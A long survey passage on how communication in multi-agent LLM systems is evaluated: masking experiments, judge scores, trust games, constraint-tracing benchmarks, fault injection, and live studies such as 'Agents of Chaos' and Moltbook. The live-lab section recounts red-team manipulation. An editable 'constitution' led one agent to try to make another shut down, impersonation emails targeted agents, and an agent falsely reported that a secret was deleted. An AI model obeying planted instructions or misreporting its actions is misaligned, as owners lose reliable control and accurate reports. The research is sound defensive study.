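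Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested the effect of message content by removing parts of it. They gave 4,133 problems in mathematics, question answering and code to groups of three agents, which exchanged messages for up to three rounds. There were five kinds of group. In two, each agent revised the previous agent's solution, with or without assigned roles. In a third, the agents held a moderated debate. In the other two, all agents saw one another's answers and settled on one by majority agreement or a vote. Running these groups with two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B produced 41,330 joint traces.

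Two researchers read 400 of these and found five kinds of content:

- an answer;
- the reasoning behind it;
- verification, in which the agent checks its reasoning or answer;
- a reference to another agent's work;
- a statement that the answer has not changed.

GPT-4o then labelled every passage in all the traces. It agreed with people on 92% of decisions, slightly less often than MAST's judge did. But its kappa was higher, at 0.88, because chance would have produced only about 33% agreement.

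The researchers then repeated the tasks with one kind of content masked, for example by blanking out all reasoning before other agents could read it. As a control, they masked random passages of the same average length, to make sure that any change came from the kind of content and not from shorter messages. The control barely affected accuracy.

Chun and Ahmed conclude that missing reasoning and verification significantly harm performance, but their results are more mixed. With one of the models, masking the reasoning made the revising group with roles 18.6% worse at mathematics and the revising group without roles 18.1% better. On question answering and code, masking reasoning changed the average over the five kinds of group by less than 2%. Masking verification raised the average on question answering by nearly 5% with both models. The case-by-case results support the conclusion better,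 because masking either kind of content turned more correct answers into wrong ones than wrong answers into correct ones.

Some figures are hard to interpret. In the revising group without roles, masking statements that the answer was unchanged reportedly improved accuracy on code by 70.4 from a baseline of 34.9%. The 70.4 can't be percentage points, because the total would exceed 100%. A relative gain of 70.4% would still be surprising, since fewer than 1% of that group's messages contained such a statement.

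Chun and Ahmed next tried to repair failures with a method they call Category-Aware Recovery Augmentation (CARA). The prompt tells each agent to include reasoning and verification, and to refer to any earlier work it has received. Software checks each message and returns it for revision up to three times if any of these elements is missing. CARA recovered up to 86.2% of failed cases according to the paper's summary, or 86.0% according to its detailed results. This best case came from math problems that the group had solved before the researchers masked part of its messages, but failed afterward. The averages over the five kinds of group are more representative of CARA's effect.

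| Task | Recovered when masking had caused the failure | Recovered when the group had failed even without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.5% and 62.9% | 30.0% and 18.5% |
| Question answering | 64.1% and 71.4% | 15.6% and 13.5% |
| Code | 47.9% and 63.9% | 4.4% and 12.4% |

In each cell, the first figure is for the version of the model trained on code and the second is for the general version. The right-hand column matters more to developers because it covers failures that happen without anyone masking messages. In that column, CARA recovered between 4% and 30% of cases on average. Chun and Ahmed suggest that when agents vote, better-structured messages can help a correct answer win but can't supply one that no agent has found.

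### Judging relevance, grounding and trust

A check for missing content doesn't establish whether the content is any good. Evaluators often ask a judge model to grade this. Raza and colleagues propose to have a judge score messages between agents for relevance and grounding, meaning whether the message bears on the task and whether evidence supports it. Their general formula for a judge's rating is

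score = Σ s × p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the judge assigns to rating s. If it gives a 60% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. This retains the judge's uncertainty, which would disappear if the evaluator recorded only the likeliest rating. For grounding, a message can be split into K claims, and a second model estimates how likely it is that the source supports each one:

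faithfulness = (1/K) Σ p(source supports claim k)

Raza and colleagues have defined these instruments for groups of agents but have not yet implemented them. *ProtocolBench* (2025), which compares communication protocols, already uses a judge that rates how clear, complete and correct the exchange between agents was on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge receives the full log of messages and tool calls and is instructed not to rely on a summary.

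A case in *GroundEval* (2026) shows why the log matters. An agent had to find out whether an employee had created a certain page in a company's document system. It answered that no such page existed and gave a fluent explanation, but it had never opened the document that would have proved it wrong. Two judge models that saw only the question and the answer gave it 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while a score calculated from the record of the agent's searches was 0.273. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, identifies the same weakness in any judge limited to a fixed set of material, and reviews judges that use tools to gather more evidence before deciding.

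Some checks against the record are simple enough to write as rules. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs its judge to flag any claim of a real-world action without an earlier successful tool call, and to assess an agent only on information the agent could see. The second rule is fair to the agent, but in a group it can leave no agent responsible for a failure, because each may have acted reasonably on the information it had.

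He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, assess messages using a model's internal activity rather than its stated judgement. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation to define six dimensions of a trustworthy message: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and language quality. For each dimension, they collected messages that violate only that one, so that a detector could learn to recognise each fault separately. The dataset has more than 20,000 samples, including messages with no faults. They took the factual errors and biased statements from existing datasets and used GPT-4o to write the rest.

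Their method, A-Trust, uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input as it produces the next piece of text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head weighs the text differently. A-Trust works in four steps:

1. The model reads the message together with its context.
2. Software measures how much attention each head gives to the message and averages this across the layers, which yields 32 numbers.
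3. Six simple statistical models (logistic regressions) turn these numbers into six probabilities, one for a violation of each dimension.
4. The system blocks the message if any probability exceeds its threshold.

He and colleagues set the thresholds to maximize the gap between correct detections and false alarms. When the system's assessment of a factual claim is uncertain, it passes the message to another model that can search the web.

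In tests with four kinds of attack on groups of agents, A-Trust detected between 77% and 90% of the malicious messages. Its false alarm rate in runs without an attack was 7% to 10%. A judge model prompted to rate the same six dimensions detected only 50% to 68%, with a false alarm rate of 4% to 10%. Blocking messages raised the groups' error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points in runs without an attack. A-Trust also needs access to a model's internal workings, but if the agents run on a closed model, a separate open-weight model can read their messages instead.

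These results concern deliberately corrupted messages. He et al. state that they did not set out to cover ordinary coordination failures, which are the more likely problem in the shop.

### The refund handoff under each method

The faulty handoff in the refund example was message 3, in which the intake agent left out that it had seen no receipt.

A labeller using MAST with the joint trace would probably mark information withholding, but other labels also fit. The intake agent had just learned the receipt rule from the policy agent, so it arguably ignored another agent's input. The payment agent paid without checking, which is incomplete verification, and the system as a whole broke a requirement of its task. The choice of label affects the repair. If the intake agent disregarded the rule, a developer should change how it handles rules. If it meant to ask for the receipt but lost the earlier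 conversation, the developer should look at its memory. Cemri and colleagues warn that the same missing information can have any of these causes.

CARA's check would accept the handoff. The message contains a decision, a reason and a statement that the agent has checked something, and it would only need to mention the policy agent to satisfy the rule on references. The check establishes that the message includes verification, but not that the agent verified the right thing. For this shop, the check would have to require every handoff of a refund above $50 to state whether the agent had seen a receipt.

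The other scores would also miss the fault. Every claim in the message is true and supported by the record, so a judge of grounding should rate it highly. The judge that looks for invented actions would find that the intake agent did consult the policy agent. None of A-Trust's six dimensions covers the fault, because the message is accurate, consistent, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written. The message does break one of Grice's maxims, that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, but He and colleagues did not turn that maxim into a dimension.

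ProtocolBench's question about completeness comes closest to catching the omission, because its judge reads the full log and could compare the handoff with the policy agent's reply.

### Do better messages lead to better results?

A shop has little reason to improve its agents' messages if better messages don't change the refunds. Nath and colleagues found that higher-scoring messages can go with worse results in block-building groups, and other evidence confirms that the connection is weak.

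*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents answered a question and revised their answers over multiple rounds. The researchers labelled 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and 500 that ended with a correct one. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, so an evaluator who rejected every debate with an error in its messages would reject nearly all the successful ones. But some errors were much more common in failed debates.

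| Fault | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Faulty agreement or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Failure to correct an error | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early (a type of faulty agreement) | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the agents corrected them. This supports reading the exchange as a whole instead of grading messages one at a time. However, the comparison is partly circular, because a debate in which a wrong framing persists to the end will usually have a wrong answer. The label is therefore close to a description of the failure it should explain, even though the labeller for the successful debates did not know the outcome.

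Pitre and colleagues also gave the same questions to groups of agents that differed in only one respect. Giving agents a tool for retrieving evidence cut the failure rate on two benchmarks from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither increasing the group from three to seven agents nor assigning explicit roles significantly changed the failure rate. At least in these debates, agents seem to have failed more for lack of evidence than because of how the group was organised.

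It may be possible to predict faults without reading the messages. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple model to predict faults one round ahead from changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence, without the text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the simple model scored 0.75 at predicting when agents would agree too early, and a judge model scored 0.57.

Developers who optimise for a judge's score face the same uncertainty. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) describes a system that redesigns its own groups of agents for scientific work. A judge rates the agents' collaboration from 0 to 1, and the system uses the judge's feedback to improve the groups. A separate program decides whether each task has succeeded. The paper does not establish how closely the two assessments agree on individual tasks.

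Chun and Ahmed's study is stronger evidence in one respect, because they changed the messages and observed what happened. A correlation between bad messages and wrong answers can arise because hard questions produce both. Masking avoids this problem because the same group answers the same question with and without the content. The experiment therefore shows that content can affect results, although the direction of the effect depended on the group and the task.

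The recovery figures are weaker evidence that better messages repair failures. CARA's agents received new instructions and up to three chances to revise each message, so they also did more computing. Chun and Ahmed don't compare this with rerunning the failed cases under a different prompt. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's tests, which used a different kind of task, a plain second attempt sometimes succeeded after the first had failed. Chun and Ahmed also applied CARA only to failed cases, so the recovery rate leaves out any problems that the groups had solved but might have got wrong under the new rules.

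A fairer test would cover every problem, solved or not. One set of groups would have to include reasoning and verification in their messages, while another would receive a neutral request to revise, with the same number of retries. Chun and Ahmed's results make that test worth running, but they don't yet show how many more tasks a system would complete if its messages met the requirement.

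## The case for staged tests with several agents

In the refund example, the payment agent paid out on a handoff that didn't mention the missing receipt. A developer can't tell from the log whether it would have stopped if the intake agent had written "no receipt seen", because the log covers only what the payment agent did with the message it got. The developer can find out by running the payment agent again with only that message changed.

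Supporters of staged tests apply the same idea to whole groups. If researchers decide what each agent knows, which agents are reliable and which messages go wrong, they can measure trust and coordination before release. Chun and Ahmed's masking experiment controlled what messages contained, and CalBench used private calendars to control what each agent knew. Other tests control how reliable an agent's partners are and how the agents are connected. The evidence for this view comes from games, benchmarks and simulated workflows, and none of it comes from commercial deployments.

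### Trust as checking that an agent gives up

People spend less effort checking the work of colleagues they trust. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used this to measure trust between agents by making them pay for every check.

Four agents, A to D, have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent holds one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, and not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

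- pass;
- pay one coin, out of a starting pool of four, to see another puzzle and solve it independently;
- volunteer a password.

A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If no agent volunteers a password, the game eliminates one at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script, and Chen chose in advance which games it would answer wrongly. The other agents have to infer D's mistakes, for example when a volunteer dies or when an agent that has checked D's puzzle endorses a different answer.

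Some models check often no matter who their partners are. Chen therefore also ran each model without memory of earlier games and used its rate of checking as a baseline. Chen measured trust as the drop below that baseline when the model could remember that D had always been right. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.86 checks per game without memory and 1.33 when it could remember a reliable D, a drop of 73%.

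| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 (24%) | 1.33 (12%) | 2.11 (25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 (24%) | 2.20 (24%) | 2.19 (25%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 (7%) | 0.42 (14%) | 1.18 (48%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 (3%) | 0.63 (0%) | 2.76 (28%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 (14%) | 1.15 (6%) | 2.32 (20%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 (26%) | 5.69 (24%) | 5.17 (22%) |

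The figures are checks per game, with the share aimed at D's puzzle in brackets. The four larger models checked roughly 60% to 85% less when D was reliable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked about 40% less, but it did little checking to begin with, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant.

A model could also check less because it has learned that checks cost coins. In that case D's record shouldn't matter, but most of the models checked more after D had made a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, checked as often after an early mistake as with a perfect partner. Its checking rose, from 2.20 to 2.87 checks per game, only when D was right for three games and then wrong in the fourth and fifth. Opus went from 1.33 to 2.51 under the same schedule. These two increases are the clearest evidence that a model came to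 trust D and then lost that trust.

#### Suspicion of innocent teammates

Chen divides the larger models by which teammates they check after a failure. After D's early mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D than they did without memory. The shares for Opus and Sonnet stayed near that baseline, and Chen concludes that these two respond to a failure by checking the whole team again, including teammates that never made a mistake.

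The shares don't show how many checks the innocent teammates received, but multiplying the table's figures gives a rough count. When D made an early mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the other teammates about 2.0 times per game, up from about 0.6 in games where D was always right. Opus's checks rose from about 1.2 to 1.6, and Sonnet's did not rise. By this count, suspicion of innocent teammates rose most in Gemini, which Chen lists as targeting the culprit. An operator who wants to know how one unreliable agent affects the rest of the system should look at both the shares and the counts.

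#### Recovery

The models checked D less as it kept giving right answers, but after 11 games most still checked it more than a partner with a clean record. The timing of D's failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D was wrong in the first two games, but only 24% when D was wrong in games one and five. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents carry their history forward as a short summary, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" but two scattered ones don't.

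That explanation doesn't account for every result. When the two adjacent failures came in games four and five, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than after the scattered failures. A good start may have protected D's reputation with Opus. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. In the last three games, it aimed 92% of its checks at D after the mid-run failures and 82% after the early ones.

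#### What the trust was worth

GPT-5.1 kept the most coins under every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had volunteered a password. Chen argues from this that forcing agents to check everything is not a safety policy. The argument holds where delay is harmful, as in this game, where every round of hesitation leads to a death, but a shop might well prefer a late refund to a wrong one.

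The ranking between those two models depended on whether D was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.1 when D was always right (3.79 coins against 3.80), but fell to 1.92 when D was wrong in the first two games, below Sonnet's 2.71. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how often partners fail before choosing a model by its score.

D's fixed script is the most serious limitation. D can't explain a mistake, promise to be more careful, or behave well until the others stop checking and then take advantage of them. Chen acknowledges that a partner able to react might produce different results. The samples are also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each schedule of failures, so Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive.

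### Working out which source is lying

Chen's agents could pay a coin to learn the truth, but in a test Anthropic published in August 2026, the agent had to rely only on other agents' reports.

A "listener" makes 10 to 15 scored decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' areas overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. If one scout says the coast road is fast and two others say it's slow, the listener has a reason to doubt the first scout's next report too.

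Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted them. The second policy shows how well a listener could do with the available information, so it separates errors due to gullibility from errors due to missing information. For example, if "trust everyone" gives the right decision 60% of the time and "learn who lies" gives it 90% of the time, a model that scores 75% has closed half the gap.

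As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models recovered more of the gap between the two policies, and the ranking was the same in all four scenarios. Anthropic doesn't state how many episodes this test included, and all the listeners were Claude models.

The score also doesn't show how a listener succeeded. It may have identified the liar, or it may have given less weight to any surprising report. The difference matters because a model that discounts surprising reports would do badly in a companion test from Anthropic, where the group has to believe the one member who knows the decisive fact.

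### Following a constraint through a group

Neither test covers the fault in the refund example, where a requirement disappeared on its way from one agent to the next. Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, built a benchmark of 900 tasks to measure losses of this kind. The tasks come from software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (the work of releasing and running software), and each involves two to six agents. The researchers plant something in each task and follow what happens to it. They use four measures:

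- **Tracer durability** is how far a unique label, which stands for a constraint, travels through the group.
- **Instruction decay** is the share of an agent's turns that break a rule after its peers have invited it to do so.
- **Consensus pollution** is the share of responses that treat a planted false statement as true.
- **Leakage** is the share of private labels from one task that turn up in the next.

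A program calculates durability and leakage by searching for the exact label, and a judge model scores the other two. To calculate durability, the researchers number the agents by their distance from the start of the group:

durability = deepest layer where the label appears / deepest layer in the group

Suppose the shop has five agents in a line, at layers 0 to 4, and gives the first one a rule labeled RECEIPT-OVER-50. The label appears in messages from the agents at layers 0, 1 and 2 but not after that, so durability is 2/4, or 0.5. If a tester falsely tells one agent that the customer has sent a receipt, and 2 of the next 8 responses rely on that claim, consensus pollution is 2/8, or 0.25. A response can count as polluted without repeating the claim. In one of the benchmark's tasks, an agent accepted a false port number and asked whether traffic on that port ran in both directions.

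No model did best on every measure. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B had the highest durability (94%) and broke planted rules in only 0.9% of turns, while consensus pollution was lowest for GPT-4.1 mini (18%) and highest for Llama 3.1 8B (40%). These are small or older models, so these scores probably don't carry over to the best current ones.

Durability also varied with how the agents were connected.

| Model | Agents in a line | Branching | Converging on one agent |
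|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76% | 77% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 49% | 21% |

When agents were arranged in a line, GPT-4.1 mini dropped the label at 16% of the handoffs where the label could have been kept. If the losses were independent, a label would remain after four such handoffs about half the time (0.84⁴). In converging groups, the model dropped the label at 33% of handoffs.

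The researchers then examined all 90 cases in which a converging group lost a label. In 47, the label reached the agent that combined the messages, but that agent left it out. In 22, the label never reached that agent, nearly always because the first agent hadn't written it into any message. In the other 21, a later agent lost it. A developer would fix the first fault in the agent that combines the messages and the second in the agent that sends them. In one task, an agent passed on a "Critical Security Constraint" that all software images must come from an approved private registry. The next agent combined this with another agent's input and wrote a complete deployment file without the restriction.

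Mazumder and colleagues take such results as evidence that the arrangement of agents matters about as much as the choice of model. But they wrote each task for one arrangement, because a code review naturally suits agents working in sequence and a consensus decision doesn't. Agents in different arrangements therefore worked on different tasks. The researchers balanced the tasks by domain and difficulty, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't isolate the effect of the arrangement.

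The measures also have weaknesses. The durability measure gives full marks to an agent that copies the label but ignores the rule, and no marks to one that restates the rule in its own words. The published decay and pollution scores come from the judge model DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the reported comparisons with human labels are for two other judges, whose kappas were 0.69 and 0.60.

### Breaking the system on purpose

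Engineers have long tested computer networks by inserting faults, such as lost packets or a crashed server, and observing the effect on the rest of the network. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested groups of agents in the same way by inserting mistakes into their responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

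Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, extended the approach to 15 types of fault and recorded how the agents responded to each one. They inserted the faults in three ways:

1. **Changing a prompt.** A model rewrites the task so that it contradicts itself, for example by asking for 10% off orders over $100 but no discount above $5. Other changes give an agent two conflicting roles or tell it to trust a colleague unconditionally.
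2. **Rewriting an output.** Software intercepts what an agent has written before it reaches another agent or a tool, and changes a fact or removes a constraint.
3. **Changing the route.** Software repeats a message, sends it back to its author or delivers it to agents that don't need it, and leaves the wording alone.

The tests covered three research systems: MetaGPT on programming, Table-Critic on questions about tables, and Camel on simulated online shopping. Each ran on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score is the share of previously solved tasks that a system still solves with the fault in place.

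A judge model also labelled each run by what became of the fault. When an agent had conflicting roles, for instance, it might ignore the confusion, produce bad output that the system filtered out, produce bad output that got through, or correct itself. Three rates sum up such labels:

- detection = tasks with a protective response / tasks with the fault
- local repair = tasks in which the response fixed the fault / tasks with a protective response
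- final success = tasks completed / tasks with a protective response

Suppose testers insert a fault into 100 tasks. The agents respond to it in 80, fix it in 60 and complete 48. The detection rate is then 80%. Among the 80 tasks where the agents responded, the local repair rate is 75% and the final success rate is 60%. In at least 12 tasks, the agents fixed the fault but still failed. Camel's agents showed a much larger gap between repair and completion when given contradictory instructions. They responded in every task and resolved the contradiction in about 90%, but completed only 12% to 13%.

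Detection rates can be misleading because Jia and colleagues always count a change to an agent's standing instructions as having triggered a response. MetaGPT therefore has a detection rate of 100% for the instruction to trust a colleague unconditionally, even though it completed none of the tasks with that instruction.

In Table-Critic, one agent judges another's reasoning and sends mistakes back for correction. The researchers told the judging agent to trust the reasoning without checking it, and then planted errors. The system still solved 6% of the tasks it had solved before with GPT-5, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3. The weaker model, DeepSeek-V3, did better because it often disobeyed and checked anyway. Chen's game measures how much an agent chooses to check, while this test measures whether it obeys an order not to, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

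Routing faults did little harm, with robustness scores above 93%. But the researchers could insert them only in MetaGPT, whose software already filters out repeated and misdirected messages, so the result doesn't show that communication faults are harmless in general. Removing essential information from a message did more harm in Camel, which still solved about 67% of the tasks it had solved without the fault. MetaGPT still solved over 90% because its agents could find the missing information in a shared pool of messages.

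The scores probably overstate some of the damage. Jia and colleagues ran each test once, and Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks in runs without a fault. It would probably have failed some of those solved tasks on a second run, even without a fault.

Inserting faults also lets testers know exactly where an error began, which the people who labelled traces for MAST had to work out from the text. *Aegis* provides 9,533 traces made by inserting errors into successful runs. Each trace records which agent was at fault, so developers can check whether a judge model identifies the right agent. Software for such tests is also becoming available. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) inserts faults between agents and keeps matching traces of the normal and faulty runs, but users still have to compare the two themselves.

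### What the objectors doubt

A fair criticism of these tests is that Chen's D and Anthropic's lying scout follow a plan whatever the other agents do. Agents in a real system react when other agents doubt them and may change what they write.

The groups in Mazumder and colleagues' benchmark are also fixed, so no agent can add a new member or stop consulting a bad one. The benchmark's three domains are all technical, so it doesn't cover customer support, medicine or finance. To apply the results, a shop that automates refunds would have to assume that constraints get lost in refund handling much as they do in the technical tasks.

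The most important objection for a buyer is that the scores may not predict anything. Mazumder and colleagues state that they have not tested whether their measures correlate with success at the task. They did show that, on Llama 3.1 8B, consensus pollution rose when the false statement was more plausible, and instruction decay rose when peers pushed harder. This is evidence that the scores measure roughly what they are named for, but not that a team with better scores gets more work right. That link can't be assumed, because in Nath and colleagues' block-building groups, good messages went with worse structures.

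### What control makes possible

Defenders of staged tests reply that finding causes requires simplification. Like Chun and Ahmed's masking, inserting a fault lets researchers compare runs of the same task, so the task's difficulty can't explain a consistent difference between the runs.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *When Messages Go Wrong*, which measures the link to task success that AgentCollabBench leaves out. They took 100 tasks from simulated websites, software repositories and office work, and ran each one with three models and three arrangements of agents, with and without a fault, repeating every combination three times. The faults made messages late, missing, incomplete, out of date or wrong. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80% ended in a failed task.

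The researchers used the same tasks in every arrangement so they could compare the arrangements. In the sequential version, a worker agent sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to an agent that decides. The flat version adds a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent. When the message to the verifier went missing, the extra line raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. With it, 584 runs that had failed now succeeded, and no successful runs failed. When an earlier message went missing, before the worker had any evidence to send, the extra line changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. The advantage therefore came from the second copy of the evidence, not from a general strength of flat groups.

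The gain was this large partly because the test was designed so that the fault never affected the second line. In a smaller test where the same fault affected both lines, none of the 18 runs succeeded. Changing the model recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures, while adding the second line recovered 19% to 27%.

The study also bears on the refund handoff, which was well formed but incomplete. Among failures with complete records, 21% were silent, meaning that the group carried on without rejecting the message or stopping. The share was 76% for incomplete messages and zero when an essential message to the verifier was missing or late. A developer who monitors a system only for errors and timeouts would therefore miss most of the failures that incomplete messages cause. Zhou and colleagues also required the evidence for the answer to arrive, so some of these failures would have passed a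 check of the answer alone. In one of them, the verifier accepted a message with three required fields missing, and the final answer was still correct.

In another part of the study, flat groups completed every task despite the faults, but in 97% of the runs an agent had accepted bad evidence. When the researchers added a check that looked for the required evidence and fetched it again if necessary, the success rate stayed the same and the number of recorded wrong acceptances fell to zero. An end-state evaluation would have shown no difference between the two versions. The shop could run the same kind of test by removing the receipt from a hundred otherwise normal cases and counting how often the payment agent pays.

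Staged tests support causal claims only to the extent that they control the conditions. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks, arrangements and software they tested. Jia and colleagues gave each of their three systems a different kind of task, so their finding that systems with a checking loop withstand faults better than linear ones could partly reflect differences between the tasks. Both teams drew their lists of faults largely from earlier studies and technical standards, so their tests can't include a failure that nobody has described yet.

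## The case for studying agents in live use

Advocates of studying live use worry most about failures nobody has described yet. They argue that live use produces exchanges nobody would have thought to stage, because it involves four conditions that staged tests usually leave out. Agents in live use have lasting memory, so a note one agent writes can influence another weeks later. Agents join and leave the group. Their tools reach real services, which can refuse a request or deliver a message to a stranger. They also encounter people and other agents that no designer planned for.

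The evidence for this claim comes from a review of security benchmarks, a live laboratory and a public forum for agents.

### What benchmarks leave out

The clearest gap in existing evaluations is that they rarely test groups whose membership changes. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and examined the 44 whose main purpose was evaluation. In 42 of these, the researchers fixed the group's membership before the test began. The other two let the system create a few new agents, but under a single administrator. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how a system admits an agent, how trust in the agent changes, or how the system removes its access.

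A test with a fixed set of agents can't cover what happens when an agent joins or leaves. Suppose the refund shop hires a courier company whose agent reports when a returned kettle has arrived. The payment agent now has to decide whether to believe a sender it has never dealt with. If the shop changes couriers, notes from the old courier's agent may stay in the case file and influence later refunds.

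The count covers security benchmarks, so tests of ordinary coordination may differ. It also doesn't prove that only live use can fill the gap. Yang and colleagues call for test environments with independently managed agents, lasting memory, outside services and changing membership. Researchers could stage the courier's arrival in one of these. The stronger argument for live use is that it can reveal events researchers wouldn't think to stage.

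### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for such events in February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and lasting memory. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, files that lasted between conversations, and access to the chat service Discord, and could edit their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The services were real, but the setting was a live laboratory, not a commercial deployment.

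Several exchanges were unplanned. In one, the owner of the agents Doug and Mira reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the same researcher had been asking both of them for access to files. Doug had refused and Mira had complied. Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to stop complying. Testing each agent separately would have shown one refusal and one failure, but not the warning that changed Mira's behaviour.

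Another unplanned contact involved an agent from outside the laboratory. A researcher had emailed the agent Ash a secret and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. At its owner's request, Ash then posted about its day on a public forum for agents. The outside agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, and the researchers learned of this only from acquaintances.

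The agent Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the other agent, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion. Shapira and colleagues point out that this kind of mistake has no equivalent when an agent works alone.

The researchers provoked other failures on purpose. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" with special rules. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules and emailed Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also sent the link to the agent Jarvis without being told to. An evaluator who opened the link before the researcher added the holidays would have found nothing wrong.

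Agents sometimes reached correct results through poor checks. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen. They also reassured each other, although both relied on the same faulty check. An evaluation that scored only the result would have counted this as a success.

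These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate failure rates, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that their "homebrewed" setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. A company that followed these recommendations might avoid some of the failures. A researcher could also now turn the constitution attack into a staged test. Doug's warning, the "arrest" and Flux's confusion are better evidence for the claim about live use because nobody set out to produce them.

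The study also shows how easily observers can misread live messages. In an earlier incident, agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange and the owner shut Flux down, but it turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. When the researchers then told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other, the two continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

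### Moltbook and the problem of authorship

Authorship is in question for millions of messages on Moltbook, the forum where Ash posted. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a place for AI agents to post, comment and vote, and Meta bought it on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). Moltbook gives researchers a large public record of messages between agents with different owners.

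The longest study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), draws on about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected from 184,909 active agents between January and October 2026. As discussions grew, they tended to gain more direct replies to the original post, but the longest chain of replies usually stayed at about three. This suggests that agents rarely sustained a back-and-forth conversation, although the analysis left out the largest discussions.

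Before measuring this, De Marzo and colleagues had to remove posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. They looked for repetitive text and for discussions dominated by a few accounts. Only 0.8% of posts met their criteria, but those posts contained about half of all the comments collected. A random sample of raw comments would therefore have consisted largely of spam.

Other comments and posts may come from people. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents usually wake on a schedule to check the forum, for example every four hours, while a person may prompt one at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. For gaps that average four hours, a standard deviation of one hour gives 0.25, and a standard deviation of six hours gives 1.5.

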